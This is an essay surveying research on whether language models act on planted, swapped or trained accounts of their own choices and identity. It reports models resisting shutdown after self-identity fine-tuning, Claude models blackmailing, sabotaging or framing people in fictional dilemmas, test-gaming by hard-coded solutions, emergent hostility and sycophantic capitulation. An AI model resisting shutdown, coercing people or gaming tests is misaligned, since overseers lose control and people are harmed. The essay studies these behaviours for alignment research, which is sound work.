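Suppose someone asks a chatbot to pick one of four kettles, and it recommends the first on the list. When she asks why, it replies that the kettle is well made. A few messages later she asks about toasters, and it recommends the better-built one. This resembles the kettle shopper's story, but here we know how the earlier explanation can reach the later choice. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it processes the conversation in its context window (the text available to it at that moment), including its own replies. The remark about quality is therefore part of the input from which it computes its advice on toasters.

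A language model doesn't need lasting memory to follow its own earlier statements. Writing a reply doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so an earlier statement has no effect in a new conversation that doesn't include the old text.

Unlike with a person, experimenters can delete a model's earlier reply, rewrite it, or attribute it to someone else, and run the conversation again from the same point hundreds of times. They already know that an earlier reply can change a later one, but they still have to find out whether it does so because the model treats the words as its own, or only as any other text would.

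### Choices that did not exist until the model stated them

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, September 2026) describes a guessing game with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model received ten numbered options and instructions to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When a later message asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten.

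The model had never made a choice, so it could not have forgotten one. Every run contained the same text up to the later question, and with fixed weights the same text produces the same internal state. Any settled choice in that state would therefore have been the same in every run. When the text did name a secret choice, the models assigned it about 99.9 percent of the probability.

Shkolnikov then picked one of the possible answers at random, left it in the conversation, and continued from there. The model's later preference matched that answer in about 99 percent of the continuations. When the model explained the choice, its reasons also fit the randomly picked answer. If the text already included a reason for the choice, the model gave that reason instead.

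In this game, "I secretly chose number 7" is a false account of the past that guides what the model says next. A standing preference can't explain why the runs differ, because they were identical until chance separated them. The game is therefore cleaner evidence than any of the human experiments that a false account can guide later action. Dennett's comparison with Updike's novels fits the game well.

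But the later behavior was only another statement about the same choice. Anyone who read the conversation could see that the answer was 7 and repeat it without thinking of the choice as their own.

### Essays for and against Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for something closer to a change of attitude by adapting the induced-compliance experiment for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favor of the Russian president Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on an unrelated topic, the normal distribution. The researchers then asked it to rate Putin's leadership and its effects on Russia, presenting this as an unrelated task and telling it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge. Its ratings still moved strongly toward the side it had just argued.

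The second study had 900 runs and varied choice. In half of them, the prompt said that GPT-4o could "freely choose" which essay to write, but that the researchers already had more of one kind and would find the other more useful. In the rest, it simply demanded one kind. The table gives the average rating of Putin, in standard deviations from the average of all runs:

| Essay | No choice | Nominal choice |
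|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Measured from the unrelated essay, the shift was about a third larger under nominal choice, in both directions. Roughly three-quarters of it also occurred without any choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come from the context window, since favorable text tends to lead to more favorable text. They argue that this can't explain the additional effect of choice, which they take as a sign that GPT-4o has something that functions like a self. To check whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it could choose, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate them. Controlling for these ratings did not reduce the effect of choice.

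The effects look much larger than those found in people. Under nominal choice, ratings after the two kinds of essay differed by *d* = 4.18. The comparison is partly misleading, because each group was one model run 150 times, and those runs varied far less than 150 people would, which makes *d* larger.

#### Who wrote the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times. In some runs GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in others the user's message supplied it. The ratings of Putin moved toward the essay's position in every version, so an essay can change the model's ratings even if the model didn't write it. Authorship may still matter, since the effect could be larger in one case than in the other.

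Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, in which every prompt offered a nominal choice, so they did not test the effect of choice. They respond to the second study by arguing that small, arbitrary changes in a prompt can have large effects on a model's output, and that there is no sign the effect of choice is any different. This is a fair warning, but an arbitrary effect of wording would not obviously make the shift larger in both directions.

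In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) rejected the charge that they had treated GPT-4o as human. They had written that it mimics dissonance and that this does not show sentience. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

Bem's theory suggests a way to explain the choice effect without assuming that the model has a self. A model that predicts how a conversation will continue could infer the writer's attitude from the circumstances, as the listeners in Bem's experiment did. Someone who wrote in favor of Putin when they could have refused probably thinks better of him than someone under orders. On this view, GPT-4o treats the commanded essay as weaker evidence of the writer's attitude.

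Researchers could test this by telling GPT-4o that another writer had produced the essay, either by choice or on instruction, and asking what that writer thinks of Putin. If the same pattern appeared, the choice effect would not be evidence of selfhood.

### Whether the models recognize a famous experiment

Another explanation is that GPT-4o is reproducing published accounts of this experiment. Its training text almost certainly included many descriptions of dissonance studies and their expected results. Vaidis and colleagues found no effect of choice among thousands of students, so a clear effect in GPT-4o fits better with a model reproducing textbook accounts of how people respond than with one reproducing how they actually respond.

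Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, devised a test for this that repeats classic psychology experiments on models in four versions. The prompt either names the experiment or presents the task as routine, and the material is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure.

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone before them has given it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83 percent of the textbook trials and 39 percent of the invented ones, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models from Meta hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

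The pattern was different for framing, the tendency to prefer a sure outcome when it is described as a gain and a gamble when the same outcome is described as a loss. On a scale where 0 means no effect, gpt-oss-120B scored 0.02 on the textbook problem without the experiment's name and 0.62 with it. Naming the experiment had an even larger effect on invented problems. If the model were repeating a remembered result, naming should have had more effect on the textbook problem, so Bose suggests that the model may have learned a more general idea of what a framing experiment is supposed to show. Sunk cost, the tendency to continue a project because of what one has already spent on it, did not appear in any version.

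Some humanlike results from models therefore occur because the prompt names the effect being tested. It is unclear whether this applies to the Putin essays. Bose did not test dissonance or choice blindness, and four of the five completed experiments used only gpt-oss-120B. Lehr and colleagues also did not name dissonance to GPT-4o, although they used an instruction typical of dissonance studies. In Bose's experiments, textbook wording did not produce conformity or framing effects unless the effect was named. If GPT-4o behaves like gpt-oss-120B, this is evidence against the idea that GPT-4o recognized the experiment.

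GPT-4o's answers do change in other settings when it can recognize a test. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* reports large shifts in its answers to recognizable mental health questionnaires. OpenAI's o1 shifted most on a questionnaire about drinking. The direction of the shift varied with the model and the questionnaire, so researchers can't simply subtract the effect of recognition from the Putin results. A better test would use an invented politician and an essay request unlike the standard one.

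### Its own answer or another model's

A less familiar task avoids much of this problem. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The main experiments used Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. After Gemma answered, it received advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 percent. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or say nothing. Gemma then gave a final answer.

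The second prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". People can't do this part of the experiment, because nobody can make them forget what they have just said. The table gives the share of cases in which the final answer differed from the first:

| | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Advice that disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
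| Invented cities, with all the facts in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

When the adviser gave no advice, Gemma never changed its earlier answer if that answer was shown. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model had received no new information. When the answer was hidden, the model's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly.

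The last row is the best evidence in any of these experiments that a model responds differently to a statement depending on whose it is. When the prompt credited the same visible answer to another model of similar size, Gemma was no more likely to stick to it than if it had been hidden. This is the reverse of what the information would justify, because another model's answer is new evidence about a city's latitude and Gemma's own answer is not.

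Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was copying its first answer without looking at the question again. They asked it which of two numbers is even and, as in a swapped trial, replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5 percent of cases and the answer it had actually given in 8.8 percent, so it was checking the question, at least when the check was easy.

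This result seems to conflict with Cummins and colleagues' finding that the essay moved GPT-4o's ratings no matter who had written it. The difference may be due to the content of the earlier text. An essay on Putin contains several paragraphs of arguments and praise or blame, which can affect a rating whatever their source. The letter "b" contains no argument, so almost the only reason it would influence the model is that the model chose it.

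Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. A simpler possibility is that speakers in chatbots' training text usually stand by what they have just said, and the models learn to continue this pattern. The label would then matter because it identifies which speaker said what. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer they could see, but newer models have since replaced them and Gemma 3.

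### Telling a model that it chose the other reply

People in the card trick could not check which face they had chosen, but a language model usually can check its earlier choice because it is still in the context window. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether this protects a model from accepting a false account of its choice.

Wu gave fifteen models 200 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply in each pair was better, and why. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other reply and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six did so in 4.1 to 33 percent. In a similar task, 50 people missed 91 percent of swaps, though they saw only the swapped reply and could not look back at their choice.

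In one example of a failure, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, called the first reply "unhelpful and repetitive" and chose the second. After the false message, it switched to the first reply and praised it as "focused, clear, and relevant".

Wu then repeated the test with a first answer that named only the chosen reply and gave no reasons. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, accepted 51.7 percent of the false messages, up from 1.5 percent. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six detected nearly every false message with or without reasons. Wu concludes that some models only check the false message against the wording of their earlier answer, which gives them little to check against when it contains no reasons. The six reliable models may have compared the two replies again.

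Wu also reports that models were easier to mislead when their preference was weak, which would fit the human results. But Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched human raters' judgment and as weak if it did not. A model can strongly prefer an option that the raters did not, so agreement with them is poor evidence of how strong its preference was.

A model may also accept a false message without believing it. Moore and Haggard's objection about politeness applies here, since chatbots are trained to be agreeable. The strongest sign of this comes from a separate condition in which the message correctly named the model's choice but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. In the thirteen models for which Wu had clean data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent. These models gave in to a user's disagreement without being misled about their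 choice.

A model's earlier statement is only one of the things in the context window that influence its answers, and models often abandon it when a person contradicts them. Gemma was also too easily swayed by disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, advice that disagreed with it moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, while advice that agreed moved it by about the right amount.

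How firmly a model holds a position also depends on the claim. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, asked four models about health claims and then challenged their answers with contrary evidence from sources of varying authority. They use "cognitive dissonance" to mean a conflict between a model's earlier answer and new evidence, rather than between an attitude and an act. The models barely changed their answers on claims that were clearly false. They changed their answers more on claims that were reasonable but too absolute, where a model can moderate its position without reversing it.

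### How a model can tell which words are its own

If a label such as "your answer" affects what a model does, it matters whether the model can also recognize its own words without one. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this in 2025 by planting words in Claude's replies and then changing its internal activity. When a model processes a text, each token produces a pattern of numbers inside it, and the model draws on the patterns from earlier tokens when it writes later ones. Researchers can find the pattern that goes with a concept and add it artificially. According to *emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, a LessWrong post on the work, the test ran as follows:

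1. The researchers planted an unnatural reply, the word "bread", as if the model had written it.
2. In the next turn the model disowned the word as an accident.
3. They ran the conversation again and added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity at a point before the planted reply.
4. The model now accepted the word as intended.

The text was identical both times, so the model's answer depended on something besides the words. It seems to have compared the reply with an internal record of what it had been about to say, which the researchers had falsified. This would be like changing a participant's memory of which face she pointed to before handing her the swapped photograph. The experiments, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), found this ability in some of the models tested. It was clearest in the strongest models, Claude Opus 4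 and 4.1, which are now old.

The test shows how a model can come to give a false account of its own reply. It ended when the model accepted the word, so it doesn't show whether the model then acts on that account.

Researchers also dispute what the added pattern does. In another of Lindsey's tests, researchers add a pattern and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. *Introspection or entropy?* reports that in open models, adding a pattern also makes "yes" a more likely answer to unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. If a similar push toward agreement occurred in the bread test, the model might have accepted almost any word. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify what it was. The models often guessed a common, concrete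 word such as "apple". This is confabulation in nearly the same sense as in the human cases, since the model has detected a real event and filled in its content with something plausible.

A later experiment makes a general push toward agreement a less likely explanation. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an older open model. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the model largely settles on a topic before it writes the first word. G. and Lindsey started its reply with "Haggis is" and later asked it whether anyone had done so. The model usually said yes. When they replaced its stored activity from the original question with activity from a question directly about haggis, it stopped saying yes. The probability of a "yes" fell below 1 percent for four of the five topics tested.

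The researchers also tested the reverse case. The model chose its own topic and correctly said that nobody had interfered, but when they replaced the stored activity so that it pointed to another topic, the model disowned its own words. This worked for all eight topics they tried, though for some only when they made the change at certain points. A push toward agreement could explain one of these results but not both. The model seems to check what it wrote against what it had been going to write, and it does so only when asked.

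G. and Lindsey also found a kind of recognition that appears in a model's predictions without asking the model about it. They measured how certain five models were about each next word while reading replies that they and the other models had written to the same questions. All five were most certain when reading their own replies. The version of Llama without chat training showed no such difference, and neither did very small models. The claim by Cummins and colleagues that a model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's now looks too strong. However, G. and Lindsey did not test GPT-4o, and a model that is more certain about its own text is not necessarily more persuaded by it.

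### Planted replies in newer models

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, June 2026) comes closest to repeating these tests on recent commercial models. It includes Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. None of the works described here repeats the tests with the Putin essays or Wu's false messages on the strongest models of late 2026.

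The team wrote about 1,500 harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text in which the model appeared to argue for the option it normally rejects, as part of its reasoning, as the start of its answer or as a complete earlier reply.

When the planted text was reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the planted position in 48.6 percent of cases. In the rest, it went along with an argument it had not made, against a preference it had kept through seven rewordings. This is the closest result in a recent model to the card trick's effect on later choices, though the model only had to name a preference, not act on it.

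Afterward the team asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 percent of the planted passages, depending on where they were, and never attributed its own text to someone else. The rate depended heavily on the prompt, and with the most helpful one the model identified 95 percent of the planted reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.5 often recognized planted text or resisted it, but not both. When the team planted a complete earlier reply, the model returned to its usual preference in 28 percent of cases while still saying that the planted reply was its own. When the team planted the start of an answer, the model said in 28 percent of cases that the words were not its own but followed them anyway.

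Recognizing planted reasoning and resisting it also depended on different features of the text. When another model reworded the reasoning, Anthropic's models recognized it much more often but were not consistently better at resisting it. Models returned to their usual answer mainly because the planted text argued against it. They seem to have followed a stable preference, and a false account of what they had said changed their answer only when it outweighed that preference. Firm opinions also made Strandberg's participants less susceptible to false accounts of what they had said.

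When Wang and colleagues replaced a reply in an existing conversation and asked the models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement unprompted, and they rarely did. A model can therefore have some ability to recognize a reply it didn't write and still continue as if the reply were its own.

Factors other than authorship also influenced whether the models claimed or disowned a text. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models were more likely to claim records of attempts to fix software if the attempts had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all of these records, including most of its own successes. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in GPT-5.2's messages, and its answers changed when the team removed them.

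## Whether accounts of the self given in training change a model's behavior

A false account planted in a conversation stops affecting a model when the conversation ends. But people were still affected a week after being shown reversed versions of their political answers, and four months after being told the false egg-salad story.

A model could keep an account of itself that long in its weights. Training changes them in a loop:

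1. Developers choose an example text, such as a question with the reply they want.
2. The model computes how probable each token of that reply is.
3. An algorithm shifts the weights slightly, so that the reply becomes more probable.
4. The loop starts again with the next example, often thousands of times.

Training on examples changes a model's weights, and every later conversation uses the changed weights even though the examples are gone. Researchers call this fine-tuning when the model can already write.

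Some chatbots also save notes from earlier conversations in a memory file, which the software copies into the context window of later ones. The weights stay the same, so the notes work like any other text, and deleting the file ends their effect. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) lists a model's exact weights and its accumulated context, including stored memory, as separate things that an operator could keep or drop. A false note such as "you recommended that kettle for its quality" might mislead a model for months. The experiments with planted replies stayed within one conversation, so they did not test this.

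### From trained habits to self-descriptions

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that models can describe a habit they have learned only from examples. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open-weight models. One used examples of a model choosing a 50 percent chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. Another used examples of a model writing code with security holes. In the third, the model had to get the other player in a game to say a word such as "ring" without saying the word itself or revealing its aim.

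The training examples never described the habit. After training, the researchers asked the models questions like "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and "What word do you want the user to say?" The models trained on gambles answered in line with their training every time, and those trained on code did so in 82 to 85 percent of cases. For the models trained on the word game, the figure was 56 to 72 percent, depending on the target word and on how much of the model the researchers had allowed to change.

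This resembles Bem's man inferring that he likes brown bread from how often he eats it, except that the man can remember his breakfasts, while the model has no record of its training examples when it answers. Bozoukov and colleagues found evidence for a simpler explanation. They searched for one pattern of numbers that, when added to the original model's internal activity, made it produce the answers in the training examples. Adding this pattern also made the gambling model describe itself as risk-seeking every time, and the coding model call its code insecure in 87 percent of cases. The same change therefore seems to cause both the choices and the description, so the model need not infer one from the other.

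The patterns for gambling and for code had almost nothing in common, and adding either pattern to a model answering the other set of questions rarely worked. So these models probably do not have a general ability to observe their own habits. Some questions are also easy to pass, since anything that makes the word "risk" more probable would help with the gambling set.

These self-descriptions are also true, unlike the shopper's. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves outside such experiments are largely generic. But *Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, reported that models fine-tuned to predict their own behavior did so more accurately than other models fine-tuned on the same data, and that they adjusted their predictions after researchers changed the behavior.

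In *Strangers to Themselves*, fine-tuning models to predict their own tendency to agree made their predictions much better but also changed how readily they agreed. On another benchmark, the training made a model's behavior more like that of other models, and so easier to predict without self-knowledge. Training a model to describe itself accurately can therefore change the behavior it describes, though not necessarily in the direction of the description.

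### From self-descriptions to choices

Hao and Ho deliberately varied the account of the self that models were trained on. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on answers to questions about what "I" refers to. In one version it meant the model's weights, and in others its running process, its model family, its objective or its preferences. Each version had 1,200 short dialogues that specified what counted as the same self and when it would end. The researchers filtered out anything that expressed a wish, a value or an intention, and had another model check every dialogue.

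They then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these things, with no effect on performance or cost, and asked the model whether to approve. The table gives the rise in rejections compared with the same models before fine-tuning:

| What "I" meant in training | Proposal | Rise in rejections |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Replace them and delete every copy | 45 points |
| The running process | Stop it and start another | 52 points |
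| The model family | Retire the whole series | 27 points |
| The objective | Give the model a different one | 8 points |
| The preferences | Give the model different ones | 24 points |

In 14 of the 20 other combinations, the models were less likely than before to reject the proposal, so they had not become more protective in general. They also responded to the details of the account. Models that identified with their weights approved of their own shutdown 74 percent of the time if an identical copy would take over, and 18 percent of the time if the replacement was an unrelated model.

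This experiment comes close to the one needed for the kettle shopper's case. The researchers changed the account, compared it with other accounts of equal length, and kept everything else the same. The outcome measure is weak, because choosing an option in a made-up scenario is still an answer to "what would you do?" The accounts also don't describe past choices, and they are hard to call false, since no fact determines what a model's "I" refers to.

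Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, measured something closer to behavior. They drew on Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, who held that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and copes with them. They fine-tuned ten open-weight models on brief first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one of six beliefs about oneself (worthless, unlovable, incapable, and the opposite of each). At most 1.2 percent of the replies contained words that named the belief.

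The models then chose among replies to 96 new situations. Most of these tested something other than immediate reactions, such as how a person explains a setback. On question types that training had not covered, models chose the reply that matched their trained belief 31 to 41 percent of the time, up from 16.7 percent. Fine-tuning on neutral replies did not have this effect. A general shift toward gloomy or cheerful answers explained part of the change, but the particular belief mattered more.

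The team had also predicted an effect on answers to factual questions. When asked questions they could answer, models that had learned the "incapable" reactions replied "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models that had learned the "capable" ones. Their belief that they were incapable was false, but it changed what they did. Lecky's poor speller is the closest human parallel.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether it matters whose reactions the model learns. They presented the same sentences in four ways and measured the rise in matching replies for Llama-3.1-8B:

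| How the training presented the sentences | Rise in matching replies |
|---|---|
| The model's own replies in conversation | 22.0 points |
| The thoughts of another person, Sam | 16.5 points |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 points |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 points |

Two other models showed the same order. A model learns the belief more strongly when it produces the words as its own replies, but it also learns most of the belief from someone else's thoughts. The model also applied the belief to other people almost as strongly as to itself, including a person who never appeared in the training. It may have learned something closer to "people are incapable" than to "I am incapable", so "self-narrative" may be too specific a name for it.

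### Training with reasons

None of these experiments varied the reasons for an act. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did so in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They wanted to stop misbehavior that Claude models had shown in three fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads in office emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and it can use the affair to blackmail him. The other two offered chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime.

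The team gave Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, several kinds of additional training and measured how often it misbehaved across the three dilemmas:

| Additional training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model resists the temptation | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it resists and more often explains its values | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
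| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

To get the explanations, the researchers generated the example replies with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, then deleted those instructions before training. The model resisted the temptation in both sets of examples, so the sets differed mainly in how it explained what it did.

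Training on the advice dataset worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, though it used about a twenty-eighth of the text, and it worked better on a broader automated audit. The advice dataset was the least like the test, because in it a user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Its quality depended on a last step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, a document by Anthropic about how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent.

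Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The experiment partly supports this, but the instructions may also have made the replies longer, more careful or better written, and no group of models was trained on equally careful replies that explained something else. The rewriting step also changed both the advice and the reasons for it.

Nobody checked whether the stated reasons had caused the model to resist in the example replies. The team uses "reasoning" to mean what the model tells the user, and the model's internal reasoning was switched off in the datasets. The training loop has no step that compares a stated reason with the actual cause of an action. If Claude had resisted a temptation for one reason and written down another, training would still have shifted the weights toward the written one. A confabulated explanation could therefore guide a model's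 later behavior as well as an accurate one, but the experiment does not show that any of these explanations were confabulated.

The researchers also fine-tuned Claude on a mixture of fictional stories about AIs behaving well and documents about the constitution that resembled ordinary web text. The stories described the characters' inner lives, including how they set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. A large amount of this mixture reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers think Claude had been treating the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as AIs do in science fiction, and that the new stories changed what it expected an AI to do.

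The improvement also survived reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that score well. When the team put versions of a smaller Claude model through this training, those that had first learned from the documents kept their advantage over those that had not. An account of the self given in training can thus outlast later changes to the weights, as well as the end of a conversation.

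A model can learn an account of a character without fully treating it as an account of itself. After training on such accounts, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude.

It is less clear how far the improvement generalizes. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Similarly, when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on dilemmas much like the test, it did better on the test but not on the broader audit. Their better methods generalized further, but they tried them mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Lindsey was writing seven months later, after Claude and other systems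 had attacked real computer systems. I would not assume from the blackmail results that a newly taught character governs everything a model does.

A closer test of the question studied in people, whether false accounts of past choices guide later action, would start with a model that picks products by their position in a list. Researchers could fine-tune one copy on explanations that attribute its picks to quality and another on explanations that attribute them to low price, then let both spend a real budget on something else. Both explanations would be false, and any difference in spending would come from their content.

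### Discounting and inoculation prompting

A person who acts under pressure should infer less about herself from the act, and something similar happens in training. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it hostile in unrelated conversations, for example by promoting anti-human views, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that even training a model to state odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can cause it.

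Their remedy was to add the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leave it out afterwards. This greatly reduced the hostility in three such cases, and the models still learned the narrow habit. A separate study, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), did the same with an instruction that asked for the bad behavior itself, such as to "hard-code" a solution so that a program passes its tests without working properly.

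Bayes' rule gives the same result for an observer of the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observer thinks 1 percent of assistants are malicious, and that malicious assistants write insecure code half the time and ordinary ones 2 percent of the time. Seeing one piece of insecure code raises the observer's estimate that the assistant is malicious from 1 percent to about 20 percent. If someone had told the assistant to write insecure code, and 95 percent of malicious assistants and 90 percent of ordinary ones would comply, the estimate would stay at about 1 percent.

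Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by "explaining away" the malice that the examples would otherwise imply, but they do not compare this with human self-perception. Anthropic's *persona selection model* article does draw a psychological comparison, with the difference between a child learning to bully and one learning to play a bully in a school play. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the underlying theory in *The Persona Selection Model*. They think that a model learns to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, so developers should ask what an example implies about that character's psychology.

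The parallel with discounting may fail, because an instruction can make the weights change less without the model inferring anything about a character. For each token in an example, training raises the model's score for that token by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave it. If the example replies are in Spanish and the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the push is proportional to 0.99. If the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" raises that probability to 0.95, the push is proportional to 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. Tan and colleagues describe the mechanism similarly, as making the examples less surprising.

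Several of their results fit this account. When they fine-tuned a model on replies that were both in Spanish and in capital letters, including the Spanish instruction during training left the model writing English, often in capitals. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Training it with "You are Bob" then helped keep it from learning to reply in Spanish, although that sentence does not excuse the behavior. Instructions unrelated to the behavior did not help. In a small test in the full paper on the Wichers study, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), how strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training predicted how much it would prevent the model from learning that trait.

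The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is also an odd excuse because it labels the model, whereas the dollar for signing a petition gave people an outside reason to sign. Children who were told they were tidy became tidier, so a theory based on human self-perception might predict that the label would make the model behave worse. The label may help because the model learns to be malicious only when something like it is present. Prompts that merely mentioned the security of the model's code could still bring out the hostility later.

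However, the size of the push does not explain why a liking for bad recorder music should make a model hostile. The persona account explains the link between the odd taste and a wider character as an inference about what sort of character writes such replies. A model could learn to make that inference about anyone.

An instruction can also increase an example's effect. Kutasov and colleagues report that telling the model to "stop at nothing" before examples of good behavior reduced misbehavior further. Two explanations fit again. Behavior that defies expectations may be more convincing, as it was when Greenwald's priest carried a sign supporting abortion. But a reply that defies its instruction is also less probable, so training on it changes the weights more.

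Two instructions that make insecure code equally probable could distinguish these explanations. One would ask for the code for a security class, and the other would say that the assistant enjoys leaving holes in code. If only surprise matters, both should protect the model from emergent misalignment equally well. If the model discounts a requested act as evidence of its character, as a person would, the request for a class should work better. Betley and colleagues found that such a request reduces emergent misalignment, but they did not compare it with a description of character that made insecure code equally probable.

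### People and models compared

The comparison includes telling one's own words from others', which also depends on training. G. and Lindsey found that chat-trained models are more certain when reading their own text, even when all the models write and read as a pirate or a scientist, so the effect is not limited to the usual Assistant style. They are most certain when reading their own text in their default Assistant role.

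In the table, "shown" means that experiments support the entry for the people or models they tested.

| Step | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the causes of one's acts | Disputed: shoppers denied the effect of position, but critics found some access in the job-applicant data | Disputed: models describe trained habits correctly, but one change may produce both the habit and the description |
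| Memory of what one did or said | Shown to be fallible: people accept swapped faces and reversed answers | Shown to be exact within the context window; untested for false notes in saved files |
| Separating one's own words from others' | Disputed: some people miss a swap, and others notice it and keep quiet | Shown in several models, but unreliable: they often claim planted replies |
| Persistence of a false account's effect | Shown for about a week with political answers; disputed over months | Shown for accounts given in training; untested for false accounts of the model's own past choices |
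| Pressure to be consistent | Disputed: self-inference or an audience can explain many of the same results | Disputed: Gemma kept its own visible answers, perhaps because speakers in its training text usually do |
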